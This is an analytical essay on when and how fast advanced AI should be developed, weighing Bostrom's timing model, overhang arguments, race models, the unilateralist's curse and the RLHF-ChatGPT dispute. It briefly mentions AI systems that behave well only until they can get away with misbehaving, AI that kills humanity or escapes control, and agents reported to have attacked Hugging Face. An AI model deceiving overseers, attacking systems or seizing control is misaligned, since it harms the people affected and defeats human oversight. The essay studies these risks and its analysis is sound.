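The strongest reply to Bostrom concerns whom he counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusion by saying he only worked out what one perspective implies. Haggstrom holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half may never appear. Bostrom does say, in the version he posted for discussion, that other important factors bear on the best timeline. He has since said that he does not claim the person-affecting stance is correct, but thinks it may be one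 part of a more complicated ethical view.

Counting future generations would change the answer a great deal. Ordinary deaths would be a small part of the harm from waiting, and the main harm would be the risk that something else ends humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best launch time balances safety progress against this background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Then the best launch comes after nearly 38 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. The corresponding figures for existing people in Bostrom's basic model were 9.4 years and 19 per cent.

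Existing people may not want what the model maximises for them either. Haggstrom expects that if the average person were offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, they would think the question mad. People care about their children's future and the survival of the world, and a count of life-years leaves most of this out. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out because the young and the old care about each other, but this argument works only for relatives who are already alive.

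Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the gains are distributed. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would accept it. He has answered that the simple model was meant to show only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that he adds further models for this reason. But those models also add up benefits across people, and the one that gives extra weight to the worse off favours an even earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

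Haggstrom's own test is informed consent. He concedes that requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population instead. A long delay would also be imposed on people who never agreed to it, including patients who might otherwise have lived. Unlike extinction, though, a delay can be ended if the majority later changes its mind.

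### Whether the far future should decide

Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, have an older argument against haste, which Bostrom himself made famous. They argue that if humanity might one day spread through space and number more than 10²³ people, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving billions of lives now.

An advocate of acceleration on the Effective Altruism Forum rejects the longtermist case for delay because nobody can predict effects so far ahead. The advocate argues that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and that no government would accept a disastrous war because a calculation promised benefits in a billion years. The advocate also thinks AI differs from an asteroid, which could end intelligent life on Earth, because AI systems that killed humanity might go on to build a civilisation of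 their own. The deaths of eight billion people would still be a terrible loss, but a longtermist would have to show that a delay makes the far future better, when it might only postpone the same outcome.

Some longtermists answer that AI systems may not be conscious, so a civilisation of them could be worth nothing. The advocate sees no reason why only biological minds should matter. Neither side can prove its point. This uncertainty favours some caution, because if there is a fair chance that the successors would have no experiences, killing humanity might destroy nearly everything of value.

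If the far future is set aside, the decision depends on ordinary estimates of deaths and extinction risk. The advocate would accept a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. Bostrom's daily figure gives about 620 million deaths in ten years, which is fewer but leads to the same two choices. One percentage point of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. Counting every death equally, a one-year delay saves more lives in expectation than it loses if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This calculation favors acceleration because it assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented all 62 million deaths that year.

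The advocate thinks a delay would achieve less than that, because the risk is very low and technologies such as aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use. That history is good evidence about faults that people survive and can correct, but not about a first failure that leaves nobody to correct it. The advocate admits that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, so someone who accepts the whole argument about the far future but puts the risk at 20 per cent may still want to wait.

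### Faster now, slower later

Supporters of the timing view can take the risk seriously and still want some progress to come early. Their main reason is the danger of an overhang, meaning capability that existing resources allow but nobody has yet developed. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause could backfire. If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers are barred from training new models, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, and society would have had no practice with weaker systems.

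Christiano applies the same idea to ordinary research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), he argues that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He later argued more generally, under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, that faster progress now tends to slow later progress because developers have already found the easy improvements.

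His example uses his estimate that an apparent one-year advance brings the final date forward by only half a year. The world then loses one year now and gets half a year back later. If a later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the gain and the loss are equal.

Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away. For the first six years, systems are too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them, and for the last four they are strong enough. The advance shortens the early period to five years and lengthens the later one to four and a half. If each later year counts double, the total is 14 both before the advance (6 + 2 × 4) and after it (5 + 2 × 4.5).

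In general, if a share *b* of the lost year comes back and a later year is worth *v* times as much as a year now, the net gain in present years is

*b* × *v* − 1

| Share of the year that comes back | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 | *v* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 |

If an advance attracts so much money that later progress also speeds up, *b* is negative, and acceleration is harmful no matter how much later years are worth.

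Christiano thinks *v* is well above 1. Governments and companies prepare more as danger becomes obvious, and he guesses that most of the safety community's work is at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, though the average difference is smaller. If *v* were 10, a speed-up would be worthwhile as long as just over a tenth of the lost time came back. Yet he thought that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful. These views are consistent only if he thinks that the average later year is worth much less than ten present years, or that little of the lost time would come back.

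How much of the lost time is regained later depends on the kind of advance. Christiano says "nobody has thought of RLHF" is an especially bad reason for progress to be slow, because somebody soon will, and everyone can then use it without building anything first. Finding such a trick early should bring the final date forward only a little. A new chip factory takes years to build, so finishing one early could bring the final date forward by nearly as much. The researcher with the new training method therefore has less reason to worry if the method is simple and other laboratories are close to it.

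### When acceleration became harmful

In 2023 Christiano judged that faster progress had probably turned from good to bad around GPT-3. He thought the world would have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level in 2018, and grown more slowly after that because developers would already have been doing larger training runs. The ten-year head start would have shrunk to five years, but society would have had longer to respond and safety researchers would have had something useful to study.

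He thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind. Good safety work might turn out to have started only once models were capable enough to show the real dangers, and if so, faster AI progress in 2023 was still helpful. Amodei's comparison of 2023 models to bacteria supports this possibility, although Amodei also has his company's record to defend.

Conjecture put the turning point at GPT-2 or whatever similar event established the current approach. That is only about a year from Christiano's turning point, but the reasons are very different. Christiano asks how much time remains and how well people will use it, while Conjecture regrets the turn to large general models. By Conjecture's reasoning, GPT-3 in 2010 would have been a disaster because it would have established the wrong approach ten years sooner.

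### When closing an overhang helps

Conjecture also objects that nobody can clearly separate closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* calls extracting everything from current methods as soon as possible "simply reckless". Shah replied that Christiano would agree that closing an overhang means finding capabilities sooner, and that the benefit comes from leaving fewer surprises for later.

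A commenter in the same thread said that benefit is clear only if three conditions hold. It must be almost certain that someone would have closed the gap anyway. Closing it early must not affect later progress, either by attracting more money through impressive demonstrations or by yielding more insights through longer experience with the better systems. And the gap must not be the last obstacle to AGI.

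In the ideal case, pressing a button would produce five years of AI progress today, capabilities would stand still for the next five years, and progress would then resume as before. Safety researchers would have the better systems for five extra years, and AGI would come no sooner. At the other extreme, if AGI is delayed only because an overhang remains open, closing the overhang would bring AGI.

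ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a useful test because it closed a gap between what language models could do and what most people thought they could do. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic guessed that it did as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The reply was that the gap would have closed soon anyway, probably with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. If so, ChatGPT met the first condition and closed the gap about four months early. It also met the third, since developers still had years of work to do on stronger models.

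The condition about investment looks much worse. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more on buildings and equipment than the year before. At $725 billion a year, they spend the critic's $10 billion in about five days. Nobody can say how much of this money followed from ChatGPT's early release, and most of it might have come a few months later anyway, but closing the gap very probably drew in some investment.

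Progress has not visibly slowed either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of capabilities rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. METR (January 2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later lowered some recent values by up to a fifth, so the difference may be a little smaller.

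These figures make it harder to assume that half of any lost time comes back. If only a quarter does, later years must be worth four times as much as earlier ones to make up for the loss. The figures don't refute Christiano, though, because he predicted slower progress than there would otherwise have been, and the later rise might have been even steeper without the early releases.

Christiano's argument also weakens as AGI approaches, because less time remains in which slower progress could make up for the time lost earlier. If 2026 is already one of the valuable later years, losing it also does more harm, so his reasoning supports slowing down now. Speed is still better at this point in Bostrom's model, because the most valuable time comes after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it. Bostrom's plan therefore requires developers to stop when competition and profit give them the most reason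 to continue.

### Acceleration that makes society adapt

An April 2023 reply to Conjecture proposes speeding up only the kinds of AI that cause society to prepare. It compares the task to a game in which a player must push a heavy pendulum into a button too high to reach directly. To gain height, the player has to swing the pendulum back towards a second button that loses the game. A player who refuses to do this will probably push in panic when time runs out.

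The main example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developers released openly in 2022. The proposal rates it as no more dangerous than human artists, but says it led people to take faked images seriously and artists to accept how fast AI can work. Because anyone could keep a copy, the company could not withdraw it under public pressure, and society had to adjust. The proposal criticises OpenAI for keeping its models closed, which may lead people to think that powerful AI will stay under control. It recommends giving AI tools to security testers who already have permission to attack an organisation's systems, so that the organisation can fix weaknesses before criminals find them.

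This argument has some support. Amodei called for a slower pace only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, despite years of theoretical warnings. But that attack involved frontier systems and harmed a real company. The evidence for harmless examples is weaker. The proposal doesn't measure how much Stable Diffusion changed anyone's preparations, and learning to distrust pictures may do little to prepare people for an AI system that pursues its own goals.

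One response to the proposal was that it would work perfectly if people knew exactly what level of AI capability was dangerous. They could then release everything up to that level, learn from many small accidents, and all stop together. In practice, they don't know what that level is or how to get everyone to stop.

Acceleration could also be selective by field. Someone suggested to the acceleration advocate on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers could speed up scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general language models. The advocate doubted that this would bring most of the benefits. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced hospital scanners, because they needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large plants for liquefying helium. Only general AI agents could speed up all the necessary work, and that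 same breadth of ability makes them dangerous. If that is right, the safest forms of selective acceleration offer the fewest benefits, and anyone who wants the cures Bostrom describes must accept much of the risk.

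## How other developers' conduct changes the answer

If everyone able to build frontier AI put safety first and trusted the others to do the same, developers could stop whenever their safety methods fell behind, without losing ground to a rival. If safety researchers needed a stronger model to study, the developers could agree to build one and keep it in the laboratory. Nobody would need a lead, because no rival would be careless. This is why Hobbhahn and Räuker treat non-acceleration as the default in such a world. The main remaining reason for haste would be Bostrom's, that people die while they wait for better medicine.

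If other developers care little about safety, a safety researcher cannot stop progress by abstaining from capabilities work. She removes only her own contribution and gives up the safety work she could have done with frontier models, which supports the side-effects view. Somebody less careful may also reach powerful AI first, which supports the control view. But neither point shows that abstaining achieves nothing or that a careful developer should join the race. Both conclusions depend on how much one participant changes the outcome.

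### When one more developer lowers the risk

A simple model shows what the control view needs. Its numbers are only an illustration. Catastrophe has a probability of 30 per cent if a careless developer builds powerful AI first, and 10 per cent if a careful one does. At the start, all the developers are careless. A careful developer who enters has a 30 per cent chance of being first, but hastens the race and so adds *d* percentage points to everyone's risk. The total risk after entry is

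0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% + *d* = 24% + *d*

Entry lowers the risk only if *d* is below 6 points, the newcomer's chance of being first (0.3) times the 20 points by which it is safer. This assumes that the newcomer's whole chance of being first is taken from careless developers. If half of that chance is taken from another careful developer, the benefit is only 3 points.

Next, suppose that three developers each believe they are the careful one, and each would add 5 points. Each expects its entry to lower the risk from 30 to 29 per cent, so all three enter. If none of them is in fact safer than the rest, the risk rises to 45 per cent. The result is different if some of them are right about themselves:

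| Entrants who really are careful | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| One | 39% |
| Two | 33% |
| All three | 27% |

The world gains only if all three developers are right about themselves, because one that is wrong cancels out the good the other two do. Even when all three are right, the gain is only 3 points.

### How competition changes safety

The entry model treats a developer's care as fixed, but competition may change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

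A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly gains a little in its chance of winning. The gain is larger when *μ* is small, because skill then matters less compared with risk-taking. The cost is extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are only one in *n*. The two balance at

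*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter and it takes fewer precautions.

The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is complete:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
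| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when taking a risk could help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to have any chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Extra teams generally increase the danger, but when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, more teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

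One result supports the control view. When everyone's capability is known, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe. But a safety-minded company that enters close behind the leader shrinks that lead, and so could make the leader choose a lower safety level even if the newcomer never wins. In the entry model, *d* would have to include this harm.

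Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same preferences, so their model can't show what happens when one team cares more about safety than the others.

### A careful developer among the racers

Recent models come closer to this case, though their careful developer is usually an ordinary one that holds back. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories as they progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them.

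In the main scenario, all three laboratories spend 50 per cent on this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one laboratory cuts its share to almost nothing, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule that imposed the first laboratory's cut on all three would reduce the risk to 6 per cent. One laboratory acting alone achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the rule would.

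The gap is so large because a racing laboratory needs a much greater reduction in risk to accept a month of delay than the industry as a whole does. Gan calculates that the extra month would have to lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 per cent for a racing laboratory, but by only 0.25 per cent for the three laboratories together. Most of the difference arises because a laboratory that slows down alone improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize, whereas a common delay leaves everyone's chances unchanged.

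These figures support the main claim of people who think abstaining alone is weak, but an 18-point reduction in risk is still substantial. In the same scenario, the risk with two laboratories is 53 per cent, so a third adds 22 points. Gan took the 75 per cent from a forecasting group's worked example and fitted the strength of competition to an assumed speed, so none of these numbers is a forecast. They do show that a developer can't assume *d* is small just because others are already racing.

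Models differ on whether the danger itself would restrain developers who are racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it wouldn't, because every player suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it. The catastrophe therefore doesn't affect any player's choice between waiting and deploying, however bad it is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms face a danger that grows as their AI gets further ahead of safety research. In that model, a high enough hazard favours slowing down, and at intermediate levels either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Restraint becomes easier if firms also count the losses they impose on society. This is the best argument for having safety-minded people in charge of the leading companies, since they would count those losses.

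The disagreement is partly about whether waiting helps. A developer who expects the same disaster from a rival's system has no reason to hold back, but one who expects safety research to catch up in the meantime has a reason to wait. Restraint also requires developers to know what others are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give up. So it may help developers to know whether a rival has stopped, even if Armstrong and colleagues are right that it is dangerous for them to know how strong that rival is.

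A careful developer may also become less careful during the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated competition. Their position in the race explained their unsafe choices much better than the level of risk or their personal attitude to risk did. A game is weak evidence about companies with boards and safety teams. But Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction, according to the texts collected in *Silent Revision* (2026). The company once committed to pausing whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. It now promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

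In the entry model, if a careful developer under pressure runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 10, the benefit of its entry halves to 3 points, which no longer justifies adding 5 points of risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

The three mistaken developers in the entry model mean well, and everyone in a real case may too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that good intentions don't prevent this kind of error. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them, and that member has probably overestimated the benefits.

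Suppose several laboratories have found the same training method, and each publishes it if it thinks publication would do more good than harm. The true value of publishing is −1, and each laboratory's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single laboratory would wrongly publish about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one publishes rises to about 50 per cent with four laboratories and 82 per cent with ten, even though none of them is selfish or biased.

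The unilateralist's curse leads to too many publications, and it also makes a voluntary pause fragile. If a pause works only when every developer joins, the developer with the lowest opinion of it can end it for everyone, so too few pauses happen.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of the group share their evidence, defer to a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how the vote would go. They can also require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one example, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of four agents should act only if their own estimate exceeds 1. The researcher with the new training method can apply this without knowing who else has it. She should ask what she would think of publishing it if she learned that everyone else in her position had decided not to.

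The curse applies less neatly to starting a company, because the model is built on the assumption that a step has the same value whoever takes it. A founder who claims to be safer than others rejects that assumption. Still, the people who found such companies are likely to be those who think they are the most careful, so a similar selection occurs.

A majority vote also raises the problem of who may vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't take a step because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the ability. Leaving them out skews the vote towards going ahead. In AI, an agreement among the leading laboratories would exclude the safety researchers who refused to work on frontier systems.

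*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a rule of conformity, because much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and he would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues largely concede the historical point, but answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember and that people used to defer to authority too much for other reasons. The objection is strong against a general rule but weaker for publishing a capabilities advance, because publication can't be undone, whereas a researcher who wrongly stays silent can publish later.

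### "Someone else would do it anyway"

People who advance capabilities often defend themselves by saying that someone else would have produced the same result. Joseph Rotblat had to consider this possibility in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, according to Bostrom et al., set the British bomb project in motion. He later left the American project because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat.

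In Rotblat's case, others could make the discovery, but this did not mean that the people he feared would use it first. The defence that someone else would make an advance anyway treats these two claims as one. It is sound when another group is close to the same result and would release it on similar terms, soon enough that the delay hardly matters. It fails if the other group's work depends on the researcher's demonstration, or if that group would have kept the result private.

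When a researcher is right that someone else would have caused the same harm anyway, her credit for the benefit shrinks too, as long as the other person would also have provided it. Suppose that having a new training method for a year does 12 units of good through safer models and 9 units of harm through acceleration. If she publishes it four months before another laboratory would have, she is responsible for a third of each, or 4 units of good and 3 of harm, so her net contribution is 1 unit. If she counts the whole year's good but only four months of harm, she gets 9 units, which is nine times her actual contribution.

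She can escape this only by showing that the good is harder to replace than the harm. A rival might be about to find a cheaper way to train capable models but have no interest in making them less likely to give harmful answers. Her version would then add a benefit that the rival's would lack. But showing that someone would have found the method isn't enough to establish this, because she also has to show what the rival would have done with it.

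The same problem affects a developer that says it is too small to speed up the race, because a developer that small is also unlikely to be first. In the entry model, halving both the chance of being first, to 15 per cent, and the added risk, to 2.5 points, also halves the net benefit, from 1 point to half a point. Becoming smaller can turn a harmful entry into a useful one only if the harm shrinks faster than the influence.

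Rivals do not always replace the work one developer gives up. In Gan's main scenario, they respond to a large cut by slowing down, so abstaining removes more than the abstainer's own work. If the commercial prize were smaller, they would respond to slight restraint by speeding up, which would offset part of it. "Someone else would do it" is therefore an empirical claim about how competitors react, and it can be wrong in either direction.

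### The United States and China

Many people fear a foreign government more than any other careless developer. The strongest case for racing, despite its dangers, is that whoever controls AGI alone could dominate everyone else for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecasts reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If AI begins to automate AI research, a lead of months could quickly become overwhelming. A country that held back while its rival secretly continued might then discover the deception too late.

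Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept much of this for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They represent the choice with payoffs for a country and its rival, and revise them as their argument proceeds. The numbers show an order of preference and measure nothing:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
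|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The last row is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back if it can rely on the other to do the same.

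Risks other than failed alignment also lower the value of a mutual race. Such a race could lead to a preventive war, give a small group the means to seize power, or weaken nuclear deterrence by making it possible to locate hidden missiles and submarines. Perfect alignment would solve none of these problems. The laws and treaties needed to address them take time, and technical progress can't speed them up much. A race also makes safety research less valuable, since a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

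Winning an AI race may be worth less than it appears, because domination may require a very large lead. A country whose AI is slightly better than its rival's may gain little, and the rival can steal the model or sabotage the data centre before the gap grows. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster, could open a wide gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems and so win nothing.

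The case for restraint depends mostly on the last revision. In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, so doubts about the prize do not by themselves justify restraint. In the fourth, taking the numbers literally, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below two in three. Supporters of racing can accept the rest of the paper but reject the value of 5, because it assumes that countries can verify and enforce an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement, and improvements in algorithms are harder to monitor than large data centres.

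Even in the fourth row, racing is the better choice if the rival is certain to race, since 1 is more than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. One country's decision to race would also make the other more likely to do so, by changing what it fears. They add that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's domination, which would make the case against racing stronger than their numbers show. They argued in 2025 that no race between states was under way, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still describes such a race as a future danger, and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

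In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country's choice between racing and holding back depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. A safe outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, and racing lowers a country's safety from 1 to 0.85. If safety is the probability of a safe outcome, a country that races can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. Two equally matched countries that both hold back can each expect 1 − *W*/2, which is more than 0.85 whenever *W* is below 0.3, so self-interest then favours a joint moratorium. Aschenbrenner would put *W* close to 1, because he expects the loser to lose its freedom.

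The argument from rivalry justifies less capabilities work by an individual researcher than people often suppose. If she publishes her training method, Chinese and American laboratories get it at the same time, so the race speeds up and the lead stays the same. The argument can support only work that stays secret in a well-guarded laboratory, as proponents of the control view recommend. Even then, it supports gaining a lead only to allow more caution, because a country that uses its lead to go faster still risks winning with a misaligned system.

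### Who counts as non-aligned

Every argument for joining the AI race depends on someone careless already being in it, but developers and governments disagree about who that is. Hobbhahn and Räuker assumed that China was more likely than most Western countries to use AI for its own advantage even if everyone else ended up worse off, though they admitted having little expertise in other countries' AI policy. A Chinese official could just as sincerely assume the same about the United States. Within the United States, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, Altman and Amodei both argue that democracies should reach AGI before authoritarian states, yet their companies compete with each other to get there.

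Calling a competitor reckless can help make developers reckless, even when nobody becomes less careful by temperament. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, five teams that don't know anyone's capability face a 20 per cent risk of disaster when *μ* is 2 and each considers a rival's success half as bad as a disaster. If each comes to consider it fully as bad, the risk rises to 60 per cent, although the teams' skills and the technology haven't changed.

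All three developers in the entry model are sincere, so sincerity can't show which of them is right. Better evidence is what a developer did when it risked losing the lead by being cautious, and whether people who gain nothing from its success, including those who stayed out of the race, agree that it is safer. If only its staff and investors think so, it should assume that its safety advantage is much closer to zero than to 20 points, and at zero, any acceleration makes its entry harmful.

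## What safety research adds to AI progress and gains from advanced models

Safety researchers can speed up AI progress even if they don't want to, because any developer can use what they publish. People who hold the side-effects view accept this speed-up because they think it is small and that safety research gains a lot from strong models. The most detailed argument about the speed-up concerns RLHF, which began as an alignment project and was later used in ChatGPT.

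### How RLHF reached ChatGPT

Christiano published his first post on the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions people rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people often can't judge the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought the method was impractical because collecting so many human judgements would be too expensive, so they took no interest in its deeper flaws. He wanted to get the method working so that researchers would take an interest in those flaws.

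When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with feedback from a program standing in for people. His manager, Amodei, convinced him to use real people straight away, and the first project went surprisingly well. A prototype with language models that year looked too weak to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who also joined in 2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team on language models, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

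Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method in its next paper until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and their effort grew into a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out.

The version used in products dealt with the objection about expense by having people rate only a small share of the answers. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate the rest.

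Christiano's plan to move on to harder problems went less well. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. He considers this the most convincing argument that starting early achieved little, since safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that suited small models. He still thinks the work on RLHF was valuable, because debate and other proposals use the same components, and because few people will work on a method's flaws before anyone has built it.

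### What the acceleration was worth

The critic Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment. He credited most of this effect to RLHF, which he saw as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that anyone else would have done the work soon. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

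Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He expected training it on examples of good dialogue, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their tone suggested. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano had called the figure "totally unreasonable", but he accepted it under this broad definition of investment. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the release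 of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

Most of the remaining gap comes from where the money went. Habryka thought ChatGPT drew in money aimed directly at AGI, and guessed that each such dollar sped up AGI three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and worried that it had brought in less careful competitors.

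These figures cover all of ChatGPT, and Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by his estimate. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years. Three tenths of a per cent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his guess that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten.

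A good test of these accounts would compare how many people kept using two free chatbots built on the same base model, one trained with RLHF and the other only on good examples. OpenAI had two models that came close to this. It trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, and used reinforcement learning with a reward model for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. But the two may also have differed in their other training data, and the successor came out only days before ChatGPT, so its sales can't show what RLHF would have achieved without the chat format.

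More evidence came in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile answers. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next best technique did not produce a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways earlier models without RLHF did not. A commenter pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of how a model responds to people who try to make it misbehave. Both men could therefore be right about what they observed, because RLHF may improve the typical answer only a little and still prevent enough bad answers to make a large company willing to release the product.

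Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who would have developed RLHF if Christiano's group had not. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka didn't count Schulman as independent, because Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had warned him that it would help sell AI. Records showing that an unconnected laboratory was planning RLHF before November 2022 would support Christiano.

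Christiano's estimate that his own work sped up AI progress by a few days is believable, since many people worked on these systems. His claim that ordinary training would have done as well is weaker because it overlooks how much companies fear bad answers. Even so, Habryka's highest estimate of the speedup from ChatGPT as a whole is about four months. The harm from that speedup depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

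### Alignment and the market

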